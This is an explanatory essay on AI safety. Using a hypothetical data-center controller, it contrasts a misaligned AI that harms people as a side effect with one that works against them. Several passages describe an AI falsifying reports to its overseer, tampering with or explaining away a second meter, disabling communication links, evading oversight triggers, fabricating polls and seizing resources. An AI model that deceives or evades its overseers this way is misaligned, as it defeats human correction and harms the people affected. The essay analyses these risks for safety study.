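# Opposition and indifference: whether a misaligned AI works against people or harms them as a side effect

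## Two ways an AI can harm people

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety worry about systems that pursue something other than what their designers wanted. Such a system can harm people in two ways. It may pursue a goal that leaves them out and hurt them as a side effect, or it may consider what they want and are likely to do, and act to prevent it. The two can cause identical damage, and much writing on AI risk does not distinguish them, but they call for different precautions. According to some of the best-known arguments in the field, an AI that merely ignores people will tend to end up working against them.

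Suppose an AI system, the controller, runs a data center that does computing work for paying customers. The controller's goal is to complete as many computing jobs as possible. It cools the computers with water from a reservoir that nearby farms also use. The reservoir holds 100 units of water, each unit can cool the computers for 1,000 jobs, and the farms need 40 units to bring in their crops. Every day the controller sends a figure for the water level to a local water officer.

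In version A, the officer files the figure and has no power over the supply. The controller would get 60,000 jobs with 60 units of water and 100,000 with 100 units, so it drains the reservoir, and the crops fail. The farms are not part of its goal, so they play no part in its calculation. It sends the officer true figures because it has no reason to send false ones.

In version B, the officer can cut the supply and will do so once the level falls to 40 units. If the controller reported the level honestly, it would lose 40,000 jobs. It therefore reports a false level, high enough that the officer leaves the valve open, and drains the reservoir as before, so the farms lose the same crops.

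### The terms

Both controllers are misaligned, meaning that their goals or learned tendencies differ from what their designers or users want. The company that owns this data center presumably did not want to ruin its neighbors. The definition includes learned tendencies because engineers train present-day systems on examples and feedback instead of writing a goal into them, and training may produce a set of habits with no single goal behind them.

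A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with another goal. Completing jobs is the controller's final goal. Getting water is an instrumental goal, and so is keeping the officer uninformed in version B. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. He also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might value only calculating the decimals of pi. If he is right, making the controller more intelligent would not by itself make it care about the farms.

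Indifference means giving a person's interests no weight, for or against, in choosing what to do. Designers can build it in without intending to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference about the rest. Its example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase and the failed crops are both side effects, meaning results that play no part in why the system acts as it does. A side effect can be welcome, and it can also be foreseeable. The controller in version A might predict exactly how many acres of crops would fail, and the prediction would make no difference to what it did.

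Opposition means choosing an action because it defeats what a person wants or would do. The false figure is an example because it gains the controller 40,000 jobs only by stopping the officer. Sending the same figure to an officer without a valve would gain nothing. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case, though they classify it as reward hacking, their term for a system that satisfies the letter of its objective by a trick. A cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones.

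The controller in version B has not stopped being indifferent. It gives no weight to the officer's interests or to the farmers'. Indifference concerns what a system values and opposition concerns why it picked a particular action, so one plan can contain both: this controller opposes the officer and ruins the farmers as a side effect. (How to tell, in harder cases, whether an agent acted for the sake of an effect or merely knew about it is an old question in philosophy, which the section "What it means for an AI to work against people" takes up.)

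Hostility is narrower than opposition. A hostile AI has harm to people as a final goal. If the data center had free cooling from another source that worked better than reservoir water, the controller in version A would stop pumping. The controller in version B would stop pumping and lying, because neither pumping nor lying would gain it anything. A controller with crop failure as its final goal would keep draining the reservoir.

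So an AI can oppose people without being hostile to them. The literature has several examples, though it usually doesn't call them opposition. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Stuart Russell's robot is sent to fetch coffee and kills everyone in the shop who is in its way. If it kills them to clear the way, it opposes them, even though its goal contains nothing about them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that helps to plan a new city. The AI settles on one layout for every neighborhood, fabricates polls that show public support, and hides negative feedback. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes that they would agree if they knew better. It opposes the residents while believing that it is acting in their interest.

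### The AI that neither hates nor loves you

The best-known statement that an AI could harm people without hating them comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers on AI risk. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he writes that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but that you are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else" (p. 333). Many people know a slightly different wording, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", from a draft dated August 31, 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006). The writer Tom Chivers took the title of a book from that version. In his *Book Review* of Chivers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the line as a warning that a superhuman AI might obliterate humanity as a byproduct of pursuing whatever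 it does value, more or less as humans did with woolly mammoths and moas.

When people quote the sentence alone, they leave out a condition that the chapter attaches to it. The preceding lines suppose an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, or some equally fast way of acting on the physical world. Yudkowsky writes that such an AI need not bother with robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion. It can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which is fatal for people unless the AI chooses with specific regard to how the change affects them. The next line adds that by the time a person has finished thinking that something should be done, that person has already lost. Yudkowsky is claiming that an AI this powerful can be lethal without hating people, because a lack of regard for them is enough, as in version A but on an enormous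 scale.

The comparison is slightly loose, because the controller takes water that farmers need, while Yudkowsky's AI takes the people themselves as raw material. Aaronson's word "byproduct" fits their deaths better than it fits the taking of their bodies, since the AI gains nothing from the deaths themselves.

The sentence doesn't cover what an AI would do while people could still stop it. Yudkowsky's own story of how the AI acquires its nanotechnology includes that stage. The AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, then finds at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the vials that come back. To do this, it has to work out what a particular person believes, fears and would agree to. A few pages earlier, he tells programmers not to count on being able to monitor or rewrite an AI against its will, and warns that "No system is secure that searches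 for ways to defeat its own security." The chapter therefore includes both ways of harming people, although the famous sentence describes only an AI so far ahead that it no longer has anyone to oppose.

It also gives no reason to expect a real AI to lack all regard for people. Supporting that expectation would require an argument about how such systems get their goals.

Later writers have put the two kinds of harm side by side, sometimes in a single sentence. In a footnote Bostrom remarks that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." People are resources in the sense of Yudkowsky's atoms, and threats in the way that an officer with a valve is. The "might" seems right, since whether people threaten an AI's plans depends on what they can do about them. Both kinds of harm also appear in an exchange on AI risk that Econlib (2016) published.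 One participant describes a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. It does not hate you, but leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. It also wants to persuade its programmers that it is friendly and to hide its real thoughts from them. Indifference is enough to explain why it would kill you to make more paperclips. Deceiving the programmers is opposition, which the participant explains by instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. The section "Why an indifferent AI may resist being shut down" examines that thesis.

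### What a second meter would do

Whether an AI is opposed or indifferent to people matters even when the damage is the same, because an AI that opposes them may also evade their safeguards. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary named after the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, argues that a similar distinction, between machines that obey and machines that rebel, is becoming irrelevant because the destruction is equally real in both cases. But its examples of obedience include both indifference and opposition. Trading algorithms set off a sudden market crash while optimizing for speed and profit, which looks like indifference. Military drones, according to simulations, may disable their communication links if those links block the mission, and a drone that cuts a link so that no order can stop it is opposing its commander. The commentary also notes that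 financial circuit breakers work by detecting anomalous patterns, and that an AI agent could learn to avoid triggering such oversight, unlike the algorithms behind the crash.

Suppose the water officer installs a second meter and reads it in person. In version A the controller goes on pumping as before, the new meter gives a true reading, and the officer gets ordinary protection against faults. If each meter fails one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will be wrong about one time in ten thousand. In version B the controller has a reason to defeat the new meter too, as long as it would lose fewer than 40,000 jobs by doing so. It might tamper with the sensor, report a plausible fault that explains the mismatch, or pump between readings. The one-in-ten-thousand figure no longer applies, because the meters don't fail independently when a single system has reason to make both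 of them fail. Banning each trick as it is discovered may not help much either. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers penalize the option a system rates best, its next choice may be the most similar option that escapes the penalty. The controller won't necessarily succeed, and a sensor that it cannot reach or explain away may still work. But besides checking that each safeguard works, which is enough in version A, the officer in version B has to consider what the controller could do about it.

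Shah and colleagues organize a safety plan around a similar distinction but draw the line elsewhere. They group risks by the precautions that suit them. One group is mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without realizing it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Mistakes involve no adversary, and standard safety engineering, such as testing, can cut the risk drastically. Misalignment, in their sense, is harm that the AI causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. They call such an AI an adversary and borrow from computer security, treating the system as an untrusted insider.

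Their use of "knowingly" is very broad. It covers harm from any cause that the AI could in principle predict, even one it cannot put into words, and they count a lending model's learned bias against minority applicants as an example. By that standard, a version A controller that can foresee the crop failure is an adversary, even though it would leave the second meter alone. This is probably the prudent way to classify controllers if a developer cannot tell in advance which one is running the pumps, though it leads to some needless suspicion. If nobody had told the controller that farms share the reservoir, emptying it would more likely count as a mistake.

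## How an AI that ignores people comes to harm them

An AI whose goal leaves people out can still harm them. The controller in version A had no instructions about farms, and it ruined them anyway. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the general reason in a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible for them, as it was for King Midas when everything he touched turned to gold.

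"Often" is accurate because many omitted variables don't change. The controller's goal leaves out both farm water and the color of the water officer's front door. No amount of optimization will change the door's color, because it doesn't affect how many jobs the computers finish. Farm water does affect that, since the computers can't use any water that the farms keep.

### A model of an incomplete goal

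Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this situation. A person cares about L features of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. The features draw on a shared budget, so they can't all increase without limit at once, and each has a lowest possible value. The person can change the world only through a robot, and she manages to tell it about only J of the L features. The robot's score, called the proxy, depends only on those J features and rises with each of them. The robot raises the proxy step by step within the budget, either to the highest possible score or, if there is none, without limit.

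Their first theorem is that if the robot ever settles down, every neglected feature will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed budget to increase a feature in its goal. That would raise its score, so the robot would not have settled yet.

That result doesn't show that the person is worse off, since she might gain more from the J features than she loses on the others. Under the second theorem, the robot will eventually bring her down to any given level of utility, however low and whichever J features she mentioned, if two conditions hold. The floor under a neglected feature must be low enough, and the set of possible states with at least a given utility must always be compact. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce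 this, because they make each further trade of a neglected feature for a favored one less worthwhile than the last. The theorem also shows that without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can pursue forever without being guaranteed to ruin her.

The robot has no picture of the person anywhere in this model. It doesn't predict her or respond to her, and whatever it does to her is a side effect. (The section "Causal diagrams that separate means from side effects" gives a formal definition.)

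In the reservoir example, suppose the true value of a division of the water is ln(data center water) + ln(farm water), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit is then worth something to whoever gets it, but less than the unit before, unlike the all-or-nothing harvest assumed earlier. The controller still counts only jobs.

| Data center / farms | Jobs (the proxy) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
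| 20 / 80 | 20,000 | 7.38 |
| 50 / 50 | 50,000 | 7.82 |
| 80 / 20 | 80,000 | 7.38 |
| 90 / 10 | 90,000 | 6.80 |
| 99.9 / 0.1 | 99,900 | 2.30 |

Starting from a 20/80 split of the water between computers and farms, the controller does some good at first, because the computers were short of water and the farms had plenty. Anyone who checked on the project before the split reached 50/50 would have concluded that counting jobs was a decent goal. After 50/50 the value falls, and by 80/20 the gains are gone. Going from 90/10 to 99.9/0.1 gives the company 11 percent more jobs but lowers the value by 4.5 points, about ten times the gain from 20/80 to 50/50. As the farms' share approaches zero, the value falls without limit.

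The proxy stays the same throughout, and only how hard the controller optimizes it changes. This is probably the model's most useful lesson about real systems, because a trial run with a weak optimizer can give an accurate result that is misleading about what a stronger one would do.

Both of the theorem's conditions matter here. If the data center and the farms drew on separate reservoirs, the controller could keep filling its own tanks without affecting the farms. If the plumbing guaranteed the farms 40 units, the controller would stop at a 60/40 split, where the value is 7.78, well above its starting level. A hard floor can therefore make an incomplete goal fairly harmless, provided the floor protects the right thing.

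Outcomes can become "arbitrarily bad" only if taking more from the features the proxy leaves out always frees something for the features it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation system doesn't meet this condition. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, since these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises for a while and then drops, but the drop is limited. Utility is 20 when all four features equal 5, and about 14 when the two measured features take the whole budget of 100, at about 7.1 each. The optimizer has no reason to push diversity below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive and would use up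 budget instead of freeing it.

### Goals that look modest

One reply is that a designer could ask for a fixed number of jobs, or for a task with an end, instead of as many jobs as possible.

The best-known story about such a task concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky suggested that a program designed to settle the hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. In the version on LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. (The section "Competition over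 resources, and whether it leads to conflict" returns to killing and displacing people for what they have.)

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of disaster infrastructure profusion. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, in a way that stops humanity from realizing its long-term potential. Bostrom distinguishes it from perverse instantiation, in which the AI does what you ask, but your request has a destructive interpretation (*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book). Minsky's machine interprets its request correctly, since people did want to know whether the hypothesis was true. The harm comes from what the machine builds to find the answer.

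Bostrom argues that putting a number in the goal doesn't obviously help. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has, so it may go on building equipment to count and inspect them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives a cleaner version of the argument. It notes that Russell's remark isn't obviously true of an AI that only needs to hit an ordinary value, then shows where such an AI might still go wrong.

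Suppose the controller should finish 50,000 jobs, and its score is −(v − 50)², where v is the number of jobs in thousands. With a bit of algebra, the expected score is

−variance of v − (average of v − 50)².

The controller can bring the second term to zero by doing what its owners hoped, which is to pump 50 units and leave the other 50 for the farms. The first term remains, because heat waves and broken fans make v vary. If the standard deviation is, say, 3, the controller loses 9 points. If it instead pumps all 100 units and keeps half of them in tanks as a reserve, it might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and the loss to 0.01. It therefore takes the reserve, which leaves the farms with nothing, just as the greedy controller did.

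How worrying this is depends a lot on the shape of the score. If the owners gave full marks for anything between 40,000 and 60,000 jobs, the ordinary plan would earn full marks about 99.9 percent of the time (assuming that v follows a bell curve). The reserve would then add only about a tenth of a percentage point, and even a small penalty for pumping would outweigh that gain. The argument therefore shows that a designer can choose a modest-looking number and still unknowingly reward an extreme amount of certainty, but not that every modest goal is dangerous.

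*AGI is likely to be cautious* draws nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty. It argues that Russell's claim is probably false in the real world, because an optimizer will push the unconstrained variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. The argument has some merit, since a controller that doesn't know whether the pumps will break when the reservoir is nearly empty has a reason to leave some water in it. But the controller is being cautious about its own goal, which protects the farms only when protecting the pumps also happens to serve them. If it is unsure whether there will be enough water for cooling, the same caution gives it a reason to take more.

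The Riemann hypothesis itself is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, which he had discovered "working with Claude", the company's AI model, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code, and dozens of people had compiled it by then.

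A machine helped settle the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the planet, but that is only weak evidence against Minsky's scenario. His machine has no goal except finding the answer, lacks the computing power to do so, and is able to seize more. Nothing in Alpöge's or the Lean communities' accounts suggests a system in that position. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes some comfort from AI having reached superhuman research before it had broad autonomy in the real world, but calls that ordering lucky and unplanned, since the companies are training their models for autonomy as well. The proof does refute one assumption of the story, that a problem this hard would take a planet's worth of hardware.

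An AI can also keep acquiring resources without ever completing the task they were meant for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that passes through an instrumental goal on the way to its real goal, where it can earn a large reward, M. Because training is imperfect, the reward the agent learns from is correct everywhere except that it gives M/20 for being at the instrumental goal. Reaching the real goal commits the agent to a very long period in an ordinary state with little reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever. Similarly, if developers slightly rewarded a theorem-proving machine for acquiring computers, they could end up with a great many computers and no proof. The paper's result depends on the layout of its example, and most tasks won't have such a long wait after success.

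### Penalties on side effects

One could try to prevent harm involving features that nobody mentioned by making the AI leave them as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model, where any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the person if the robot holds every unmentioned feature constant. They also point out that it is hard to ask a robot to avoid affecting a large set of features when it has no list of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to penalize change in general.

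*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, proposes penalizing an agent for each state of the world it makes harder to reach, compared with a baseline such as the agent doing nothing. Moving a chair adds little to the penalty because the agent can move it back, but smashing a vase adds more because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact.

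Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent a handful of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's score for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

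Here R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at the i-th of the N auxiliary goals from then on, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the vertical bars, the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them, so Minsky's machine would incur a penalty for each new supercomputer even though no one had thought to forbid it.

In the reservoir example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is irrigating fields, and each unit of water pumped reduces the controller's ability to do that by one. Each unit then adds 1,000 jobs to the controller's score and subtracts a penalty of λ. If λ is 900, the controller drains the reservoir. If λ is 1,100, it pumps nothing and the data center overheats. No value of λ makes it stop halfway, because the penalty per unit never changes. The penalty would have to grow as the farms ran short, and someone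 would have to tell the controller how badly farms need water, which is the kind of information the penalty was meant to do without. Real auxiliary goals are seldom this linear, so the example exaggerates the problem, but designers do have to tune λ.

The other difficulty is that the formula measures what the agent could do, and people may not have the same options. If the controller pumps the water into its own tanks, it can still irrigate the fields, so the penalty is small even though the farmers have no water. *Be Considerate*, the source of the coffee-shop example, addresses this sort of problem by having the agent directly weigh its effects on other agents.

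Penalties can also give an agent new reasons to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state has a reason to push the dish off the belt, because once the person eats the sushi, that can't be undone. In another, the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An agent penalized for departing from what would have happened without it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks as it would have anyway. The methods used in the 2018 paper and by Turner and his colleagues avoid much of this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which leaves the agent nothing to gain by undoing its earlier work.

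In the sushi case, the agent is no longer ignoring the person, because it moves the dish to stop them from eating. Similarly, a controller penalized for any fall in the reservoir would have a reason to shut the farmers' sluice gates. Both are acts of opposition caused by a penalty meant to curb side effects.

Results in richer settings have been encouraging but limited. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent can easily destroy living patterns while pursuing its task. They report that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks with much less damage. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extended version of the penalty as one of five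 separate objectives in strict order of priority. It ranks above the task but below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth. Nayebi proves guarantees for agents that have these objectives. Training a large model to have them is a separate problem, because a penalty in a reward function helps only if the model learns the intended objective from it.

### Slow harm on a large scale

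The examples so far each involve a single AI pursuing one goal. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he thought the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong. In the first half of the essay, AI makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, while what it can't measure falls behind. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crimes.

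At first, companies that chase profit mostly serve their customers, and police forces that try to reduce complaints mostly make people safer. As the optimization gets stronger, the easiest way to improve these measures changes. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and the police lower complaints by hiding failures and suppressing the complaints themselves. People sense that something is wrong, but the institutions that would have to fix it are also guided by measures. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society goes. This resembles the reservoir table, with the whole economy in place of the data center, and it has the same early period in which everything improves.

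In the first half of Christiano's story, no AI plans to take over, but the systems still work against people. A system that suppresses a complaint does so because of what the complaint would lead to, so the harm doesn't come purely from indifference. The story suggests that strong pressure to raise a measure will lead a system to act against the people who keep its score from rising.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this is a claim about agents who serve their principals badly. Economists have studied such agents for decades, he argued, without finding that smarter ones make things drastically worse. That is a fair challenge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal-agent model does produce drastic losses, but those losses depend on the contract never changing and the agent never stopping. Human principals renegotiate, fire people and sue.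 Christiano worries that they will do this less well once they can't judge the work without help from the same kinds of systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could irreversibly lose their influence, and possibly go extinct, without any AI system making a grab for power. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems become cheaper and better substitutes in each of these roles, that need weakens, and people lose much of their ordinary leverage. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive and content, somewhat as governments that live off oil do now. Changes in one domain can also speed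 up changes in another. For example, companies that have replaced their workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws speed up the replacement.

The weakest step in this argument is probably the assumption that people would let it happen. If AI systems did what their users wanted, millions of people would have capable advisers telling them that their position was weakening and what to do about it. People would also still own property and, in democracies, vote. The reply is that each company or country may see the danger and continue anyway, because any that stops loses to those that don't, and that property and votes protect people only as far as the state chooses to enforce them. There is historical support for both sides, since societies have repeatedly reined in profitable harms, such as leaded gasoline, but have often taken decades to do it. Much depends on whether people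 would still have leverage by the time they tried to use it, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### Would an AI that never opposes people be safe enough?

Suppose the officer in version A has a valve that shuts off the data center's supply, and the controller never lies about the water or touches the valve. The farms are at 50 units. The officer reads the meter once a week and will close the valve if the farms are down to 40. If the controller takes one more unit a day, the officer will stop it before the farms fall below about 33, which saves most of the water. If it takes ten units an hour, the reservoir will be dry in five hours, and the officer won't find out until the next reading a few days later, even though the meter is accurate.

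Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in general terms. In their model, a person who can change the robot's goal at regular intervals can keep benefiting from it, even though she never manages to describe everything she cares about. At each check she tells the robot to work on the features that currently gain the most value from an extra unit of resources. In the reservoir at 20/80 that means the data center, where an extra unit is worth four times as much as on the farms, and at 50/50 she switches the robot off. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world too fast for her to respond, and doesn't stop her from changing its goal. If it might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

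An AI that never opposed people would be much less dangerous, because ordinary safeguards like the second meter would keep working on it. It would still be unsafe if it acted faster than anyone could check, or did harm that no one was measuring. A working valve also doesn't help much if the town has come to depend on the data center for most of its taxes and the council tells the officer to leave the valve open.

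## What it means for an AI to work against people

Readers can tell that the controller in version B works against the water officer because the example states its reasons. With a real system, people usually see only what it did, so they need a definition of opposition that they can compare with behavior. The definition should also give sensible results in cases less clear-cut than the reservoir.

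Three features set the version B controller apart. It has some model of what the officer wants or is likely to do (representation). It picks the false figure because doing so defeats the officer (purpose). When the officer changes methods, the controller changes its own (adjustment). A definition of working against people could require all three or only some of them.

Philosophers have debated similar conditions for decades, mostly with examples from war and medicine. They usually ask which acts are permissible, but their distinctions are also useful when the only question is what an AI is trying to do.

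### Two bombers

Much of this work concerns the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

The usual illustration is a pair of pilots. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes at length Michael Bratman's 1987 version, in which both pilots want to weaken an enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will kill the children in a school next door. He has worried about this a lot and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

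Strategic Bomber may well have thought harder about the children than Terror Bomber has. So an AI that represents people, even in detail, is not necessarily working against them.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that Terror Bomber has an intention to kill the children, which Strategic Bomber lacks, and that an intention plays three roles in a person's planning. First, it creates problems to solve. Terror Bomber has to work out when the children will be in school, and Strategic Bomber doesn't. Second, it rules out other plans. If a certain troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber can't order it without ruining his own plan, while Strategic Bomber can. Third, it guides what the person does. If Terror Bomber hears in midair that the children have moved to another school, he changes course, whereas Strategic Bomber keeps flying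 toward the plant.

The false figure has all three marks. The version B controller has to work out which number will satisfy the officer, and perhaps how fast it should fall each day to look natural. It has to reject otherwise good plans that would expose the false figure, such as publishing its pump logs to attract customers. If the officer starts comparing its figures with rainfall records, the controller has a reason to make them agree. The crop failure has none of the marks in either version. The controller never works out how to make crops fail, and it never rejects a plan because the plan would save them. If a wet summer saves them, it does nothing to counter that.

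Bratman adds that Strategic Bomber might also have bombed the school if that had been his only option. The two pilots may therefore be willing to do the same things and differ only in their options. Di Nucci treats this as a problem for the doctrine, which may have to permit one pilot's act and forbid the other's even if each would have done the same in the other's place.

The controllers in versions A and B could be copies of the same program. In version A, the program sends true figures because the officer can't do anything with them, and a developer could watch it for years in that setting without seeing it lie. Opposition is therefore best understood as a feature of a choice in particular circumstances. A system that has never opposed anyone might still do so in different circumstances.

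An observer can also look for Bratman's marks without first deciding whether the system did wrong. That matters because people tend to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two people who divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman, one to save five workmen and the other to save a rare wildflower. The death plays the same part in both plans, so anyone who says that only the wildflower lover intended it is letting a moral judgment decide a question about intention. People reading about an AI that wiped a company's records could easily make the same mistake.

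### Using people and removing them

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to restate the doctrine of double effect so that it didn't depend on whether anyone intends the harm itself. He calls harmful agency direct if harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose by way of their involvement, and indirect otherwise. Terror Bomber's agency is direct because he needs the children to be under his bombs. Strategic Bomber's is indirect because he would be just as successful if the school were empty.

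Quinn also divides direct agency into two kinds. One "benefits from the presence of the victim," and the other "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents" (quoted in McMahan 2018, *Nonresponsible Killers*). McMahan notes that the agent harms someone as a means in both kinds, but uses the person only in the first.

McMahan uses an example to distinguish removing someone as an obstacle from harming them as a side effect. You are running from a murderer, and your only escape is across a narrow, wobbly bridge where a hiker is standing. If you shake the bridge to tip her off, you remove an obstacle. If you run across, foreseeing that your steps will shake her off but ready to leap over her if she hangs on, her death is a side effect. Similarly, a controller that shuts the farms' sluice gates to keep the farmers from drawing water removes them as obstacles, whereas one that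 pumps until their intake pipes run dry harms them as a side effect.

Suppose the officer also controls a second reservoir upstream, and releases water from it when the lower one is nearly empty. The controller can use the officer by reporting a false low level, which gets it an extra 30 units. The controller in version B would be better off if the officer with the valve disappeared, but this controller would lose 30,000 jobs if the officer upstream disappeared. A quick way to tell whether an agent is using people or removing them is therefore to check whether it would be worse off without them.

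McMahan also borrows the term "moral obstacle" from the philosopher Gerhard Øverland. A moral obstacle is someone who doesn't physically block a plan but whose presence is a reason against it, like a bystander behind the person you are about to shoot in self-defense. The farmers in version A are moral obstacles to draining the reservoir. An indifferent controller gives their interests no weight, so it can't recognize them as moral obstacles and has no need to remove them for that reason.

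An AI that uses people does not always oppose them. Reporting a false low water level to the officer upstream is opposition, because the officer would refuse to release the water if told the truth, and the lie gets around that refusal. Yudkowsky's AI, which takes people apart for their atoms, also uses them, but their wish to stay whole is not why it does so. If they tried to stop it and it acted to prevent that, it would then oppose them.

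Quinn suggested that using people is harder to justify than removing them. For someone designing safeguards, though, removal is probably the greater worry. An AI that depends on people has some reason to keep them around, and it has most reason to remove the people who could stop it.

Philosophers disagree about how much moral weight these distinctions carry. Jonathan Quong argues that they explain why it can be permissible to kill an innocent person who threatens you but not an innocent bystander. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) replies that they aren't enough to explain it. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) compare two ways of saving valuable books from a bomb in a library, both of which kill Mary. In one, you send her, unsuspecting, to fetch the box that contains the bomb. In the other, you carry the box to the table where she is working and run. You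 use Mary only in the first case, but they find the two equally hard to justify. This seems right, so calling the farmers' ruin a side effect doesn't excuse it.

### Victims who only need to seem dead

Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980) raised a problem for the distinction between intended harm and harm as a side effect. Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would have worked just as well. On this strict view of what a person intends, he intends only the appearance of death, and almost nobody who harms others for a purpose intends the harm.

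Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that something has to produce the appearance of death, and the bomber has chosen killing over alternatives such as holograms or mind-altering drugs. The deaths are therefore a means to the appearance, which is a means to surrender.

The reply doesn't cover a harder case that Delaney takes from Mark Johnston. An enemy sits in an impregnable fortress and can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The attacker detonates the weapons over towns, the screens register the explosions, and the enemy surrenders. This looks like terror bombing, even though the deaths don't help bring about the surrender, since the explosions alone change the screens.

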